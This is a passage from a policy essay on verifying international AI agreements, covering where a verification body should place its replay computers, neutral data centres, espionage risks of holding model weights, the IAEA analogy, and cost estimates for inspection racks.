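A supplier could also hide something in the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that rivals could not rule this out for the most advanced chips without examining how companies design and make them, which the companies would resist. The chips that rivals can check properly are older and slower. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same work on chips from different makers and checking whether the results roughly agree. The body would then need to buy several kinds of machine, which is another reason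 not to spend everything on one large cluster.

The country that hosts the cluster has more immediate power. It could seize the building by force, whatever the treaty said, and it controls which people and equipment reach the site. Harack and colleagues propose neutral data centres, preferably in countries not closely aligned with either side. The inspected and inspecting states would both examine the building, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. With several such sites in different countries, no host could win concessions by threatening to close one.

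Harack and colleagues also suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines, in case someone attacks the site. This would protect the models, but it would let a state stop a check that was going badly for it. The treaty should treat an unexplained wipe as obstruction and require the state to submit to the same check again.

### Several countries' models in one building

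The strongest argument against a central cluster is that it would be a very attractive target for spies. A model with a trillion weights fits on a drive that a person can carry. Developers would keep their own copies, so each copy they sent to the body would be another to protect. If the body held the models of six companies, a single break-in could expose all six. Replay increases the risk because it also requires the training code and data, which would help a rival build its next model.

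The body could reduce the danger by holding one model at a time and erasing it after each check. But as Harack and colleagues point out, its staff would still remember what they had learned. They consider restricting human assessors to reporting "compliant" or "not compliant", and banning them from working for a government or a leading AI company for some years afterwards. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would usually be unworkable.

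Nobody has yet shown that such a site can be secure against a determined state. Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly begin immediately, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Lucid Computing, the company building a test site for AI verification in Europe, cites a progress review that rates the security of replay servers as "not on track". According to the same review, nobody had started trying to break replay systems to find their weaknesses. Lucid's first test site will have only 16 chips, and the company says it is not ready for use in a treaty.

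### What published proposals say about who should hold the machines

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Only three include re-running declared work. The comparison leaves out the design of institutions.

One of the three is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would create a technical body to coordinate the reruns, but its article on checking how developers use their chips does not specify whose machines would do the work.

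The draft treats secrecy inconsistently. Inspectors may not remove data from a training site, yet the technical body may ask for snapshots of the model. The body must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Taken literally, this rule would send each country snapshots of the other's models. This is presumably an oversight, but it shows how easily a body that collects models could spread them. A real treaty would need an exception for model weights.

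The other two proposals focus on security. Baker and colleagues want small trusted clusters with chips that the verifier would supply, and the verifier could be either a rival state or an international body. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the things governments would have to start on early.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. These experts broadly agree that sensitive checks need machines both sides can trust, but they say much less about who should own and pay for the machines and employ the people who run them.

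### The view that the IAEA is the wrong model

Krawec reports that people often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable because of differences in the technology, doubts about enforcement or the different role of states. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, for instance, have called nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for governing AI.

The objection is good where laboratories are concerned. A developer handing over a model would risk far more than a plant operator handing over a gram of plutonium oxide, and methods for testing models change much faster than methods for measuring plutonium.

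One alternative is to have no international body. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories without going inside, and could weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. If only the United States and China signed an AI agreement, each could bring its own machines to secured rooms in the other's data centres, and neither would need a third party to convince it that the other was complying.

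Other countries would then have to take the word of one power or the other. Baker and colleagues think they might accept this, since the United States has good reason to watch China closely, and vice versa. That seems reasonable as long as the two don't agree to overlook each other's violations.

Another option is to build the checks into the chips, which would be attractive if governments can't find an auditor they all trust. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board found little agreement among experts on whether this could work between states. The most optimistic expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

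Krawec would rather judge the IAEA's tools one at a time than accept or reject the whole agency. A shared database of public information about AI doesn't need a treaty body, but compulsory chip inventories do. The same approach works for compute. The critics have a strong case against a central laboratory that collects everyone's models, but that is not a reason to do without independent staff and machines.

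### Which work should go where

An AI verification body needs its own computers, but most of them should be in secured rooms at the data centres it inspects. The body would then control the verification calculations without removing the model from the site.

This may be affordable if the body is willing to work slowly. Suppose there are six sites where companies train the largest models, and each has one of the body's Vera Rubin racks. Over a year, a rack could replay about 180 segments of a 5×10²⁷ FLOP run. If the developer had falsified 1% of the segments, the chance of finding at least one would be:

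1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 84%

One more rack at headquarters would bring the total to seven. The racks would cost about $92 million to install, close to the price of the Seibersdorf project, and about $38 million a year to run with 100 staff. These estimates depend heavily on Nvidia's claim about the new chips' speed. If the chips were no faster at replay than the previous generation, a rack could replay only about 45 segments a year and would have a 36% chance of finding a false one. The body would then need four racks at each site to do as well.

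AI institutes could contribute people and tests instead of machines. An institute would send its testing software to the secured room, and the verification body would run it there. Institutes from rival countries could then examine the same model without receiving a copy.

| Work | Best place | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing segments at random, keeping hashes and secret test texts, making controls | The body's machines at headquarters | An agreement between only two states, each of which could do this for itself |
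| Replaying training, re-running recorded answers, testing unreleased models | The inspected site, on the body's machines | Confidential computing that could withstand a state, which would make a shared neutral data centre safe |
| Taking chips apart and scanning them | Two or more national facilities in rival countries | Too few rival countries with the right microscopes, in which case the body should buy its own |
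| Testing models that anyone can download, and running proficiency tests | National facilities, or rented cloud capacity | Test material that has to stay secret, which should run on the body's machines |

The cost depends heavily on the number of sites. If training became so cheap that 60 sites needed inspection, a rack at each would cost nearly $800 million. A neutral data centre that developers took turns using might then be worth the risk. Faster replays would also raise the cost. If members wanted each replay of 300 segments finished within about six weeks, every site would need 14 racks, and equipping six sites would cost $1.1 billion.

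A strict limit on training would reduce the compute a verification body needs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a rack of previous-generation chips could replay 0.3% of the largest permitted run in about 12 hours, so one rack could serve many developers if inspectors moved it between sites and wiped it each time.

If China's evaluators stayed out of the network, the body would need to hire more evaluators of its own, including Chinese ones.

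These checks cover only the work that developers declare. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to become unworkable before the other parts of verification, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. They report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. If the members can't account for most of the rest, they should probably spend their next $13 million on finding chips rather than on another rack.
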